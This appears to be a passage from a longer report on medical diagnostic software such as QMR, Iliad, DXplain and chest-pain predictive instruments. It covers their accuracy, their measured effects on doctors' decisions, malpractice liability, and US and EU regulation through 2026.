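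The scores also depended on how researchers handled cases whose diagnoses were missing from a program's knowledge base. Berner and colleagues found that programs did better when their knowledge bases contained the diagnosis. The range of 52% to 71% covers all 105 cases, whereas the INTERNIST-1 trial left out cases with missing diagnoses. Riches and colleagues give figures for only 63 of the cases, probably the ones whose diagnoses all four programs contained. On those cases, the share of relevant suggestions ranged from 21% to 46%, compared with 19% to 37% on the full set.

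A more recent test shows how much one program's score can vary on the same set of cases. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) ran the current version of DXplain on 36 difficult cases that other researchers had written in the 1990s. The team came from the laboratory that built DXplain, and its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses.

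| Correct diagnosis listed by | Without laboratory results: top 5 | Without laboratory results: top 25 | With laboratory results: top 5 | With laboratory results: top 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DXplain | 28% | 56% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 28% | 39% | 22% | 58% |

DXplain's accuracy was 28% or 72%, depending on how much information it received and how far down its list of diagnoses the researchers looked. It never scored below GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5, both now old models, but none of its leads was statistically significant. In the top-five results, Gemini 1.5 scored higher than GPT-4 without laboratory results and lower with them. With 36 cases, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

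### Doctors using Iliad and QMR

*Decision Support Systems* (1995), a yearbook review of the field, called diagnostic accuracy the obvious first step in showing that such programs could benefit health care. But a program's list of diagnoses helps a patient only if a doctor uses it.

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, gave Iliad or QMR to 216 people at three academic medical centers that had not helped develop either program. A third were internal medicine faculty, a third senior residents and a third fourth-year medical students. After training, each person worked through nine of the 36 cases that Feldman and colleagues later reused. For each case, they listed up to six possible diagnoses, consulted the program and then revised their list.

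The researchers scored each list for diagnostic quality, and the average rose from 5.7 to 6.1 after consultation. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before consultation and 45.4% afterwards. That net gain of about six percentage points combines two larger changes in opposite directions, which the published counts make it possible to separate:

| | Correct diagnosis listed after | Not listed after | Total |
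| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

For every two correct diagnoses that participants gained, they lost one that they already had. Some of the losses may not have been caused by the program. Anyone with six diagnoses on the list had to delete one to add another, and people who look at a hard case twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. The study had no group that took a second look without a program, so some of the gains might also have happened anyway.

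Students gained more than residents and faculty. The obvious explanation is that they were readier to take advice, but simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Let *a* be the share of cases in which someone has the correct diagnosis before consultation, *g* the chance of gaining it when it is missing, and *l* the chance of losing it when it is there. Then

net gain = (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

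In the whole trial, *g* was 20% (232/1,171) and *l* was 15% (117/764). *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2015) reports that accuracy excluding the students rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, which implies that the students' accuracy rose from about 26% to about 35%. If *g* and *l* were the same for everyone, the formula would give a gain of 3.5 points for residents and faculty and 10.8 for students. The actual gains were 4.4 and about 9 points. So the students could have gained more simply because they had more diagnoses to find and fewer to lose.

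At the same rates, someone who already had the correct diagnosis in more than about 56% of cases would have done worse after consulting the program. The true break-even point is probably higher, because doctors who are usually right may be less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis. But these cases were chosen to be difficult. Doctors are right more often on an ordinary ward, so a program would have fewer errors to correct there and more chances to talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis.

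### Program scores and users' gains

Friedman and colleagues found that QMR improved its users' diagnostic quality more than Iliad did. They reported the improvement as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by a measure of how much scores vary. The difference would have been hard to predict from the two programs' own scores.

| | Iliad | QMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases in the version tested with doctors | 920 | 623 |
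| Share of experts' diagnoses listed, 1994 cases | 27% | 30% |
| Correct diagnosis listed, pooled across studies | 62% | 64% |
| Cases in which users dropped the correct diagnosis | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Effect size for users' diagnostic quality | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The pooled accuracy figures from Riches and colleagues are rough, and Iliad's could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 86%. Still, the two programs looked about equally accurate, and QMR had more than twice the effect on its users even though Iliad covered about 50% more diseases. Users dropped correct diagnoses about equally often with either program, so QMR's advantage must have come mainly from helping them find more new ones. Its functions for comparing pairs of diseases may have helped, though Iliad could suggest what to investigate next. The comparison shows that programs with similar accuracy don't always help users equally, but two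 programs are too few to show that accuracy never predicts usefulness.

A program can help only with cases its user would otherwise get wrong. If a doctor is right on 40 cases out of 100, a program that is right on those 40 and 20 others can add at most 20 correct diagnoses. A program that is right on only the 60 cases the doctor misses can add up to 60. Both programs would score 60 out of 100 in a test without users.

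*Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users* (Elstein, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) had already suggested that a reasonably accurate program might change little. In this pilot study, 16 doctors and students used Iliad, which listed the correct diagnosis in 38% of cases, a rate about midway between those of the residents and the attending physicians. Yet in more than 70% of cases, consulting Iliad did not change the position of the correct diagnosis on the user's list. A hospital that read only the accuracy figures might have expected Iliad to help residents diagnose more like attending physicians.

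The quality of a program's output on a case did seem to affect how well physicians diagnosed it. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, had 108 physicians diagnose written cases with QMR, after sorting the cases by difficulty and by how good QMR's information on them could be. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could offer better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions.

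This is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because nobody in the study worked without the program, and doctors do better on easy cases with or without a computer. The result for QMR's information is more persuasive, since a prompt that names the right disease could plausibly help, but the cases QMR handled well may also have been easier for doctors.

A later study suggests that the output itself depended on the user. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues gave 70 residents two to four hours of training in QMR and two months of access to it. Each resident then diagnosed four difficult cases, first alone and then using QMR however they liked. The researchers had picked cases for which QMR, used optimally, could put the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions. They saved the last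 screen each resident looked at.

Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently than those who had not thought of it and needed the help most. Residents already considering it may have entered the findings that pointed to it, or asked the program about it directly. Changes in the residents' answers depended on whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen, and their initial diagnoses strongly influenced them throughout.

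Friedman's participants had also written down their own diagnoses before they consulted Iliad or QMR. Advice may work better before a doctor has settled on an answer. In a randomized trial with simulated patients, Kostopoulou and colleagues gave general practitioners diagnostic suggestions early on, which improved their accuracy by 6%. The researchers noted that this compared favorably with the gains from Iliad and QMR.

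## Chest pain programs and what doctors did with their predictions

The doctors who tried Iliad and QMR only had to list possible diagnoses. An emergency doctor seeing a patient with chest pain also has to decide whether to send the patient home or admit them to an ordinary ward, a telemetry unit (where staff monitor the heart's rhythm remotely) or a coronary care unit (CCU), which provides intensive care. Sending someone home with a heart attack can be fatal. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982) describes how fear of missing such patients led doctors to admit people whenever the diagnosis was uncertain. In the early 1980s about 1.5 million Americans a year entered CCUs with suspected acute heart disease, and half of them did not have it.

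A program that predicted heart attacks more accurately could free many of those beds, but only if it changed doctors' decisions. Several research groups built such programs, and between them they measured both the predictions and the decisions.

### Goldman's decision tree

The cardiologist Lee Goldman and colleagues built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. According to Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department*, the first question is whether the electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) shows certain abnormalities, not known to be old, in at least two places. A patient with these changes goes straight to the CCU. For other patients, later questions include whether the pain is stabbing and whether pressing on the chest reproduces it.

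Every path through the tree ends in one of 14 groups. Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, lists the share of patients in each group who had a heart attack. It was 75% in the group with the ECG changes and 11–26% in five others that the protocol also sent to the CCU. In the remaining eight it was 1–8%, so a doctor who followed the tree perfectly would still have sent some heart attack patients somewhere other than the CCU.

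The tree did not need the Leeds program's independence assumption, because each group's percentage came from patients with the same series of answers. The disadvantage is that the groups are small. Goldman's team built the tree from 1,379 patients, an average of fewer than 100 per group.

*A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) reports a test of the protocol on 4,770 new patients at two university hospitals and four community hospitals. The protocol's sensitivity for heart attack was 88.0%, against 87.8% for the physicians, and its specificity was 74%, against 71%. The difference in specificity was statistically significant. The physicians sent 29% of the patients without heart attacks to the coronary care unit, and the protocol would have sent 26%. Goldman and colleagues put the relative reduction at 11.5%,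 without adversely affecting the admission of patients who went on to need intensive care.

The comparison was a little unfair to the physicians because the researchers treated a decision to use the CCU as a prediction of a heart attack. A physician might have sent someone there for another good reason, such as worsening angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), and the researchers would have counted that as a false alarm. The protocol only had to predict heart attacks, and the researchers scored it on that.

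Goldman and colleagues wrote that the protocol should not override careful judgement in individual cases, and that only a further study could show whether physicians would do better with its help.

### The trial of stickers and flowsheets

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) ran a study of this kind at an urban teaching hospital. Lee had also worked on the 1988 protocol. The trial covered 1,921 patients in six cycles. In each cycle, doctors received risk estimates and triage recommendations for five weeks and went without them for another five, with two-week gaps in between to let any effect wear off. Doctors received the advice only in writing, on flowsheets and stickers, while they were evaluating the patient and, if the patient stayed in hospital, again each day before morning rounds.

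| | With estimates | Without estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted to hospital | 52% | 51% |
| Admitted to CCU | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |
| Average cost | $7,822 | $7,955 |

The trial was too small to detect the improvement expected from the 1988 figures, although Lee and colleagues concluded from it that information alone, without human contact, had not affected how doctors managed these patients. The hospital sent only 10% of its patients to the CCU, so a relative cut of 11.5% would have lowered the rate by about one percentage point. Detecting a change that small reliably would take roughly 20,000 patients. For hospital admissions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 percentage points fewer with the estimates to 5.5 points more, assuming similar numbers of patients in the two kinds of period. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on admissions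 but could have missed a smaller, useful one.

### Seven findings and a calculator

A Boston group, led first by Michael Pozen and later by Harry Selker, built an instrument to predict acute cardiac ischemia. This is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the term covers both heart attacks and unstable angina, so the target was broader than Goldman's. The first version used logistic regression:

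P(ischemia) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₇*x*₇

Each *x* records one finding and each *b* is its weight. Medical Algorithms' *Revised instrument of Pozen et al* lists the seven findings. Four come from the patient: pain in the chest or left arm, chest discomfort as the main complaint, a previous heart attack, and use of nitroglycerin for chest pain. The other three are changes in the ECG. A finding with a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of ischemia by about 2.7, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 40%. The Leeds program counted each finding in full, even when two findings usually occur together. Statisticians avoid this double counting by fitting all the weights together.

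Pozen's group fitted the weights to 2,801 patients at six New England hospitals and then ran a trial with another 2,320. A research assistant worked out each probability in about 20 seconds on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor, who was free to ignore it. *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary* (1988) reports a 30% fall in CCU admissions among patients without acute ischemia. It suggests that the instrument may have corrected doctors who overestimated the risk, or reassured doctors who already thought ischemia unlikely but were afraid to act on that belief. If it reassured them, it could have changed their decisions without being any more accurate than they were. Goldman and colleagues pointed out that Pozen's group did not report the instrument's accuracy in the trial.

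An emergency physician whose letter appears in *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984) was uncomfortable that the rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% when doctors had the instrument. Chance could easily produce such a difference in a trial of this size. But the trial could not rule out a real increase, and a few extra missed heart attacks could outweigh the benefit of freeing many beds.

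### Two uses in 71 patients

Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tried the instrument at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. Nurses asked the four questions about symptoms and history, and doctors read the ECG and looked up the probability in a table on a worksheet. The instrument kept most of its accuracy at the new site, unlike the Leeds program, which had lost much of its accuracy when it moved. The average predicted probability was 52.5% for patients with ischemia and 28.1% for those without it, and the predicted and actual numbers of cases correlated closely (*r* = 0.925).

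The staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients. Corey and Merenstein thought the consent forms and randomization might be discouraging the staff, so in a second phase they dropped both, left the worksheets in a dispenser and visited once a week. Doctors then used the instrument for 2 of 71 eligible patients.

MYCIN's developers had said that doctors didn't use it partly because of the typing, but the Pittsburgh worksheet took 30 to 60 seconds. Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used it most, and only one thought the time was a problem. All six said the probability told them nothing they did not already know, and none wanted to keep using it. Several doctors also noticed that a patient with an obvious heart attack on the ECG could get the same probability as a patient with an old, unrelated fault in the heart's electrical conduction. After seeing such an error, they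 trusted the instrument less with later patients.

Doctors saw no value in a tool that had cut unnecessary CCU admissions by 30%, perhaps because it changed few of their decisions. Corey and Merenstein calculated that the reduction meant a changed decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. A doctor judging the tool from memory would mostly remember patients for whom it had changed nothing. At the Pittsburgh rate of use, 2.8%, the same benefit would reach about one patient in 570. The hospital saw about 90 eligible patients a month during the first phase, so that would be about one changed decision every six months.

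Their evidence on the decisions themselves is too limited to add much. False alarms fell from 71% to zero among 16 patients in the intermediate care unit. Among 22 patients in the CCU, they rose from 18% to 45%, but that difference was not significant.

### A probability printed on the electrocardiogram

Joni Beshansky, who worked on the instrument in Boston, told the trade publisher Relias Media in *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED* that nobody wanted to walk around with a calculator. The team then put the probabilities on a wall chart, but staff pinned other papers over it. In 1993 a revised version called ACI-TIPI went into computerized ECG machines. Doctors already ordered ECGs for these patients, and the machine now printed the probability at the top of the tracing.

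In *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, Selker and colleagues (1998) compared decisions with and without the printed probability for 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. The effects differed by type of patient, the hospital's supply of beds and who made the decision.

| Patients | Sent to | Not printed | Printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ischemia, hospitals with relatively large CCUs | CCU | 15% | 12% |
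| | Home | 49% | 52% |
| No ischemia, seen by unsupervised residents | CCU | 14% | 10% |
| | Telemetry unit | 39% | 31% |
| | Home | 45% | 56% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with relatively large CCUs | CCU | 26% | 13% |
| | Home | 20% | 22% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with large telemetry units | Telemetry unit | 68% | 59% |
| | Home | 10% | 21% |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | CCU or telemetry unit | 96% | 96% |

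The result for unsupervised residents is the most impressive. They sent home 11 more of every 100 patients without ischemia, and the overall change in where they sent patients is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008). The Leeds program had also helped junior doctors most. The result in the first two rows is weaker (*p* = 0.09). Splitting patients into several groups also makes it more likely that an impressive result will appear by chance, although Selker and colleagues said the effects varied with bed capacity and supervision as they had expected.

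The unchanged 96% is reassuring about safety, at least on this measure. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005), a review of 100 controlled trials, records no improvement in deaths, complications or rehospitalization from the ACI-TIPI trial. This is a weak criticism, since the instrument's main achievement was to keep healthy people out of hospital beds.

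Advice was printed on the ECG in this trial, while Lee and colleagues used stickers, but sample size may account for much of the difference in results. Lee's trial could have missed an effect about as large as the increase of three percentage points in discharges in the second row.

The history of the Boston instrument is better evidence that delivery matters. Doctors' decisions changed when a research assistant handed them the probability, but they almost never used the form when they had to fetch it and fill it in themselves. But convenient delivery did not guarantee success. Garg and colleagues also list a 2002 trial by Selker's group at 28 hospitals, in which the ECG included recommendations about clot-dissolving drugs. Neither prescribing nor patients' outcomes improved by the review's standard, though some secondary or subgroup analyses found better prescribing.

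Some doctors may not have needed the number. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* reports that residents' odds of admitting a patient to the CCU fell by more than 80% after someone described the instrument at a departmental conference, at least six months before the planned trial began. The residents' sensitivity and specificity matched the best the instrument could achieve, whether or not they used it. Something else may have changed at the hospital around that time, but the result resembles the one from the Leeds teaching package. Most of the benefit may come from learning which seven findings matter, which a doctor has to do only once.

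### ACORN and the reasons advice fails

The British program ACORN, which Jeremy Wyatt helped to develop, was a rule-based system meant to let nurses make decisions about emergency patients with chest pain. This was sensible, since a nurse may see the patient well before a doctor does. Wyatt's 1989 field trial measured the time until a doctor saw the patient, the time until transfer to the CCU and the total time in the department. Garg and colleagues counted a trial as a success if at least half of its outcomes improved significantly. ACORN did not meet that standard, so at most one of the three times can have improved significantly. All three also depend on whether a doctor or a bed is free, which a program that advises nurses cannot change.

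Wyatt later helped to write a general list of reasons why such tools fail to change practice, in Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), *Decision tools in health care*:

- Clinicians do not use the tool, perhaps because it is slow or they don't see what it is for.
- The advice comes too late, or they cannot understand it.
- The advice does not convince them.
- They are convinced but cannot act, for example because they lack equipment or a drug costs too much.
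- They were already doing as well as the circumstances allowed.

Inaccuracy appears in this list only as one of several things that can make advice unconvincing. The Pittsburgh doctors fit the first and third items, and the doctors in Lee's trial, who already used the CCU sparingly, may fit the last. Liu, Wyatt and Altman advised developers to start with the action they want to bring about and work backwards, instead of starting with the program's accuracy.

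In the chest pain trials, Lee and colleagues supplied recommendations and saw no change, while ACI-TIPI printed only a probability and did have an effect. A 2005 review by Kawamoto and colleagues, which AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, quotes, found the opposite pattern. Systems that recommended an action had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than systems that only assessed the patient. Perhaps a probability was enough in the ACI-TIPI trial because the doctor was about to make the one decision it bore on. Part of the advice in Lee's trial arrived on the wards, after the doctor had already admitted the patient.

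### The wider trial record

Garg and colleagues looked for trials that compared care with and without a decision support system. They excluded studies that measured only a program's accuracy, so most of the famous wins over doctors did not qualify.

| Purpose of system | Trials measuring practice | Trials in which practice improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Reminders for preventive care | 21 | 16 (76%) |
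| Managing a known disease | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 29 | 19 (66%) |

Two of the four diagnostic successes were the Boston trials of 1984 and 1998. The other two were a system that increased screening for mood disorders and a system that cut the time to diagnose a blocked bowel from 16 hours to one hour. Five diagnostic trials also measured patients' outcomes, and none found an improvement, though most were too small to detect one.

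With only ten trials, a success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so diagnostic systems may not do worse than the others. But there is a plausible reason why they would. A doctor who gets a reminder about a flu vaccine usually agrees that the patient should have it and had forgotten, whereas a diagnostic program has to change the doctor's mind.

Systems that prompted users automatically improved practice in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that users had to start themselves. This fits the experience with the Boston instrument. But *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, a later analysis of 162 randomized trials, found that systems presenting advice within electronic charts or ordering software were less likely to succeed. Doctors who see many such messages may learn to click past them. Only 13% of the trials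 in Garg's review measured the effect on workflow, and more than half of the systems in those trials took more time and effort than paper.

Garg and colleagues found the largest difference between trials run by a system's developers and trials run by others. Practice improved in 51 of 69 trials (74%) when the evaluators had also built the system, but in 5 of 18 (28%) when they had not. In the later analysis of 162 trials, the odds of success were also about four times higher when developers evaluated their own systems.

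Differences in measured trial quality explain little of the developers' better results. Garg and colleagues scored every trial for methodological quality, and adjusting for the scores changed the odds ratio only from 6.7 to 6.6. The scores covered matters such as randomization and follow-up, but not whether a developer chose a favorable hospital or never published a disappointing result. As with the abdominal pain tools, developers may also get better results by being on hand to help, and in 21% of the trials staff paid from research funds entered the data. Researchers' presence may matter even when they did not build the tool. In Pittsburgh, the share of eligible patients for whom staff used the instrument fell from 12.6% to 2.8% once the randomized trial ended.

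## Liability and regulation of diagnostic programs

The accuracy trials did not settle who is responsible when a program's wrong advice harms a patient. The surgeons in the 1971 Leeds trial never saw the program's output. MYCIN's developers acknowledged that legal questions remained open, and they never let it prescribe on a ward.

Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked who should use medical programs and in what situations. They also asked what legal status a program has when it gives medical advice. Miller had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Meisel was a lawyer. Courts had set no standards for diagnostic programs, so writers on the subject in the 1980s mostly argued by analogy from the law on doctors, drugs and other products.

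### Careless doctors and defective products

In both the United States and Germany, a patient claiming malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The standard is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Commentators in the 1980s were fairly certain that courts would apply the same principles to a doctor who used a diagnostic program. The doctor would remain responsible for judging its advice, as with advice from a textbook or a colleague.

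The patient might also sue the company that made the program. Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. US courts apply this rule to products, not services, and a diagnostic program resembles both. The company sells identical copies, as it would thermometers, but each copy does work that a consulting physician would do. Commentators expected strict liability to apply only in special circumstances.

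The closest court decisions concerned printed information. In the 1980s, US appeals courts treated faulty aeronautical charts as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), another appeals court declined to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. The judges compared the charts to a compass and the book to pure ideas. They remarked that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for, but the case did not involve software, so the remark set no precedent.

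A maker could also argue that the doctor was responsible. In US drug law, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, whom lawyers call a learned intermediary. The same reasoning could protect a software company that had told doctors about its program's limits. But it assumes that the doctor can recognize bad advice. In the case of McCarthy's cholera patient, the doctor would have had to know already that replacing fluid was more urgent than giving tetracycline.

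Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, argued that physicians could also be liable for failing to use a technology, even an uncommon one, if it was accessible and reduced the risk to patients. There was a precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. The argument was weak for the diagnostic programs of 1989, since few had reduced the risk to patients in a trial.

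### When the doctor overrides the program

Suppose a program and a doctor each diagnose the same 1,000 patients with abdominal pain.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program right | 750 | 150 |
| Program wrong | 50 | 50 |

The program is right about 900 patients and the doctor about 800. One of the 150 patients in the top right cell has appendicitis, which the program ranks first. The doctor overrides the program, diagnoses non-specific pain and sends the patient home, where the appendix bursts. The patient's lawyer can now show the court a printout with the correct diagnosis. The doctor may have had a good reason to disagree, perhaps something felt during the examination that the form had no space for, but the printout makes it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

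Suppose the doctor suspects appendicitis in one of the 50 patients in the bottom left cell but defers to the program's diagnosis of non-specific pain, and the appendix bursts. The doctor can truthfully say that when only one of them is right, it is the program three times out of four. That is a reasonable defense, but an incomplete one if the law expects the doctor to judge each piece of advice. The patient could also sue the maker, but would then face the question of whether the program is a product.

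These two cases can push doctors in opposite directions. Let *q* be the chance that the program is right when it and the doctor disagree and one of them is right. Let *F* be the expected legal cost to the doctor of a wrong diagnosis after following the program, and *O* the cost after overriding it. A doctor who cared only about legal costs would follow the program when

(1 − *q*) × *F* < *q* × *O*

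Suppose a doctor and a program disagree, and the program has probability *q* of being right. Let *F* be the doctor's liability for following the program when it is wrong, and *O* the liability for overriding it when it is right. If both errors are equally harmful, the patient is better off when the doctor follows the program whenever *q* is above 50%. The doctor's legal interest matches the patient's only if *F* and *O* are equal. If *q* is 75% and *F* is more than three times *O*, the doctor has a legal reason to ignore the more accurate program. If the doctor knows something the program doesn't, and this lowers *q* to 40% for this patient, the doctor should override the program. But if *O* is twice *F*, overriding has an expected liability of 0.8*F* and following has 0.6*F*, so following is legally safer.

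The doctor could also avoid consulting the program. The same 150 patients would get a wrong diagnosis, but no printouts would contradict it. Unless courts accept the argument of Hafner and colleagues, this gives doctors an incentive not to use an accurate program.

Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, argue that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision, because trained people remain "so far" best able to provide care. A program's head-to-head win over doctors is evidence against part of that premise. In the example, letting the program decide every case would produce 100 more correct diagnoses. A doctor who could spot the program's 50 avoidable errors would add another 50, so the case for human control depends partly on how well doctors can spot such errors. Users of Iliad and QMR in the trial by Friedman and colleagues judged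 the programs' advice imperfectly and sometimes gave up correct diagnoses.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years to resolve, so researchers have used invented cases to estimate how courts would treat AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

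| Doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected that advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected that advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave a nonstandard one, so disapproval in the second row could reflect either the rejection or the dose. Averaging the rows separates the two effects. Among US adults, following the AI added about 0.4 points and giving the standard dose about 0.3. Among German physicians, who stand in for the experts that German courts appoint, following the AI added 0.5 points and giving the standard dose 0.2. Among German adults, following the AI added 0.2 points and giving the standard dose 0.3.

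Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. But their test counted any difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among US adults, as equal. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point penalty the same people gave for rejecting standard advice, so the test could have missed a meaningful difference.

In an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (2 Minute Medicine, 2025). When the AI had missed the brain bleed too, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 65.2% and 78.7%. If the brain bleed percentages measured *F* and *O* in the example, a self-protective doctor would follow the program whenever its chance of being right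 was above 41%. The experiment is only a rough guide to *F*, because the radiologist who agreed with the AI had not given up a correct diagnosis to follow it.

When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong also reduced the share siding with the patient, to 34.0% for the brain bleed and 56.4% for the cancer. Error rates seem just as relevant when a doctor overrides an alarm. If most alarms are false, as in the walk-in clinic example, doctors are usually right to override them, but a trial concerns the one patient for whom the alarm was correct.

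*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested another way to reduce blame, with 282 participants. In its scenario, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when the radiologist had read it only once. The diagnosis and the injury were the same, so jurors must have been judging how the radiologist worked. Real jurors also hear opposing experts and argue with one another, so these results cannot predict verdicts.

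### US rules for advice a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its draft software policy, circulated in 1987 and revised in 1989, would have exempted programs that left room for competent human intervention before they affected a patient. The exemption would have covered most programs that printed advice for a doctor to read. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

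Congress adopted a similar idea in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that a program must meet to avoid being a device:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as an ECG machine.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
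- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, so advice for patients does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly and treated a program as a device if it gave a single answer or a risk score. The FDA relaxed this on January 6, 2026, and reissued the guidance on January 29. It still holds that a single answer fails the condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

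Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment and can withdraw its leniency later. They also warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. As recently as January 2025, the FDA had rejected a petition to rescind its stricter 2022 guidance, according to the National Law Review.

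The FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Despite its poor results in Calgary, QMR would probably avoid regulation if it showed its reasoning well enough. The Boston heart instrument had a much stronger trial record but would probably be regulated as a device, because it analyzed ECGs and supported an urgent decision. MYCIN closely resembles an FDA example of a lightly regulated program that recommends an antibiotic, but treatment decisions for meningitis would probably be too urgent for its advice to qualify.

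The exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the program, and a program doesn't need to have outperformed anyone to qualify. The FDA recommends telling doctors about the data behind the program, the results of validation studies, and any missing or unexpected inputs for the patient. FDA officials said in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that a language model can also qualify if it sufficiently enables this kind of review. Doctors who can review a program this way may still miss its errors.

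### The European position in December 2026

European device law has no matching exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software intended to inform the diagnosis of individual patients is generally a medical device, and an independent body usually has to assess it before it can be sold. Such a device is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act if it uses AI, but the Act's high-risk obligations do not apply yet.

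The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Medical devices belong to the second group, even when the software is the entire device. The rules could change again before then. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

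Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, makers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and declare the system's accuracy. They will also have to design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The Act does not require the system to match or outperform doctors.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, takes effect sooner. Member states must bring their laws into line by December 9, 2026, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product, which settles a question for Europe that US commentators debated in the 1980s. Germany is replacing its Product Liability Act on the deadline, and Pinsent Masons notes that AI decision-support tools will be subject to strict liability.

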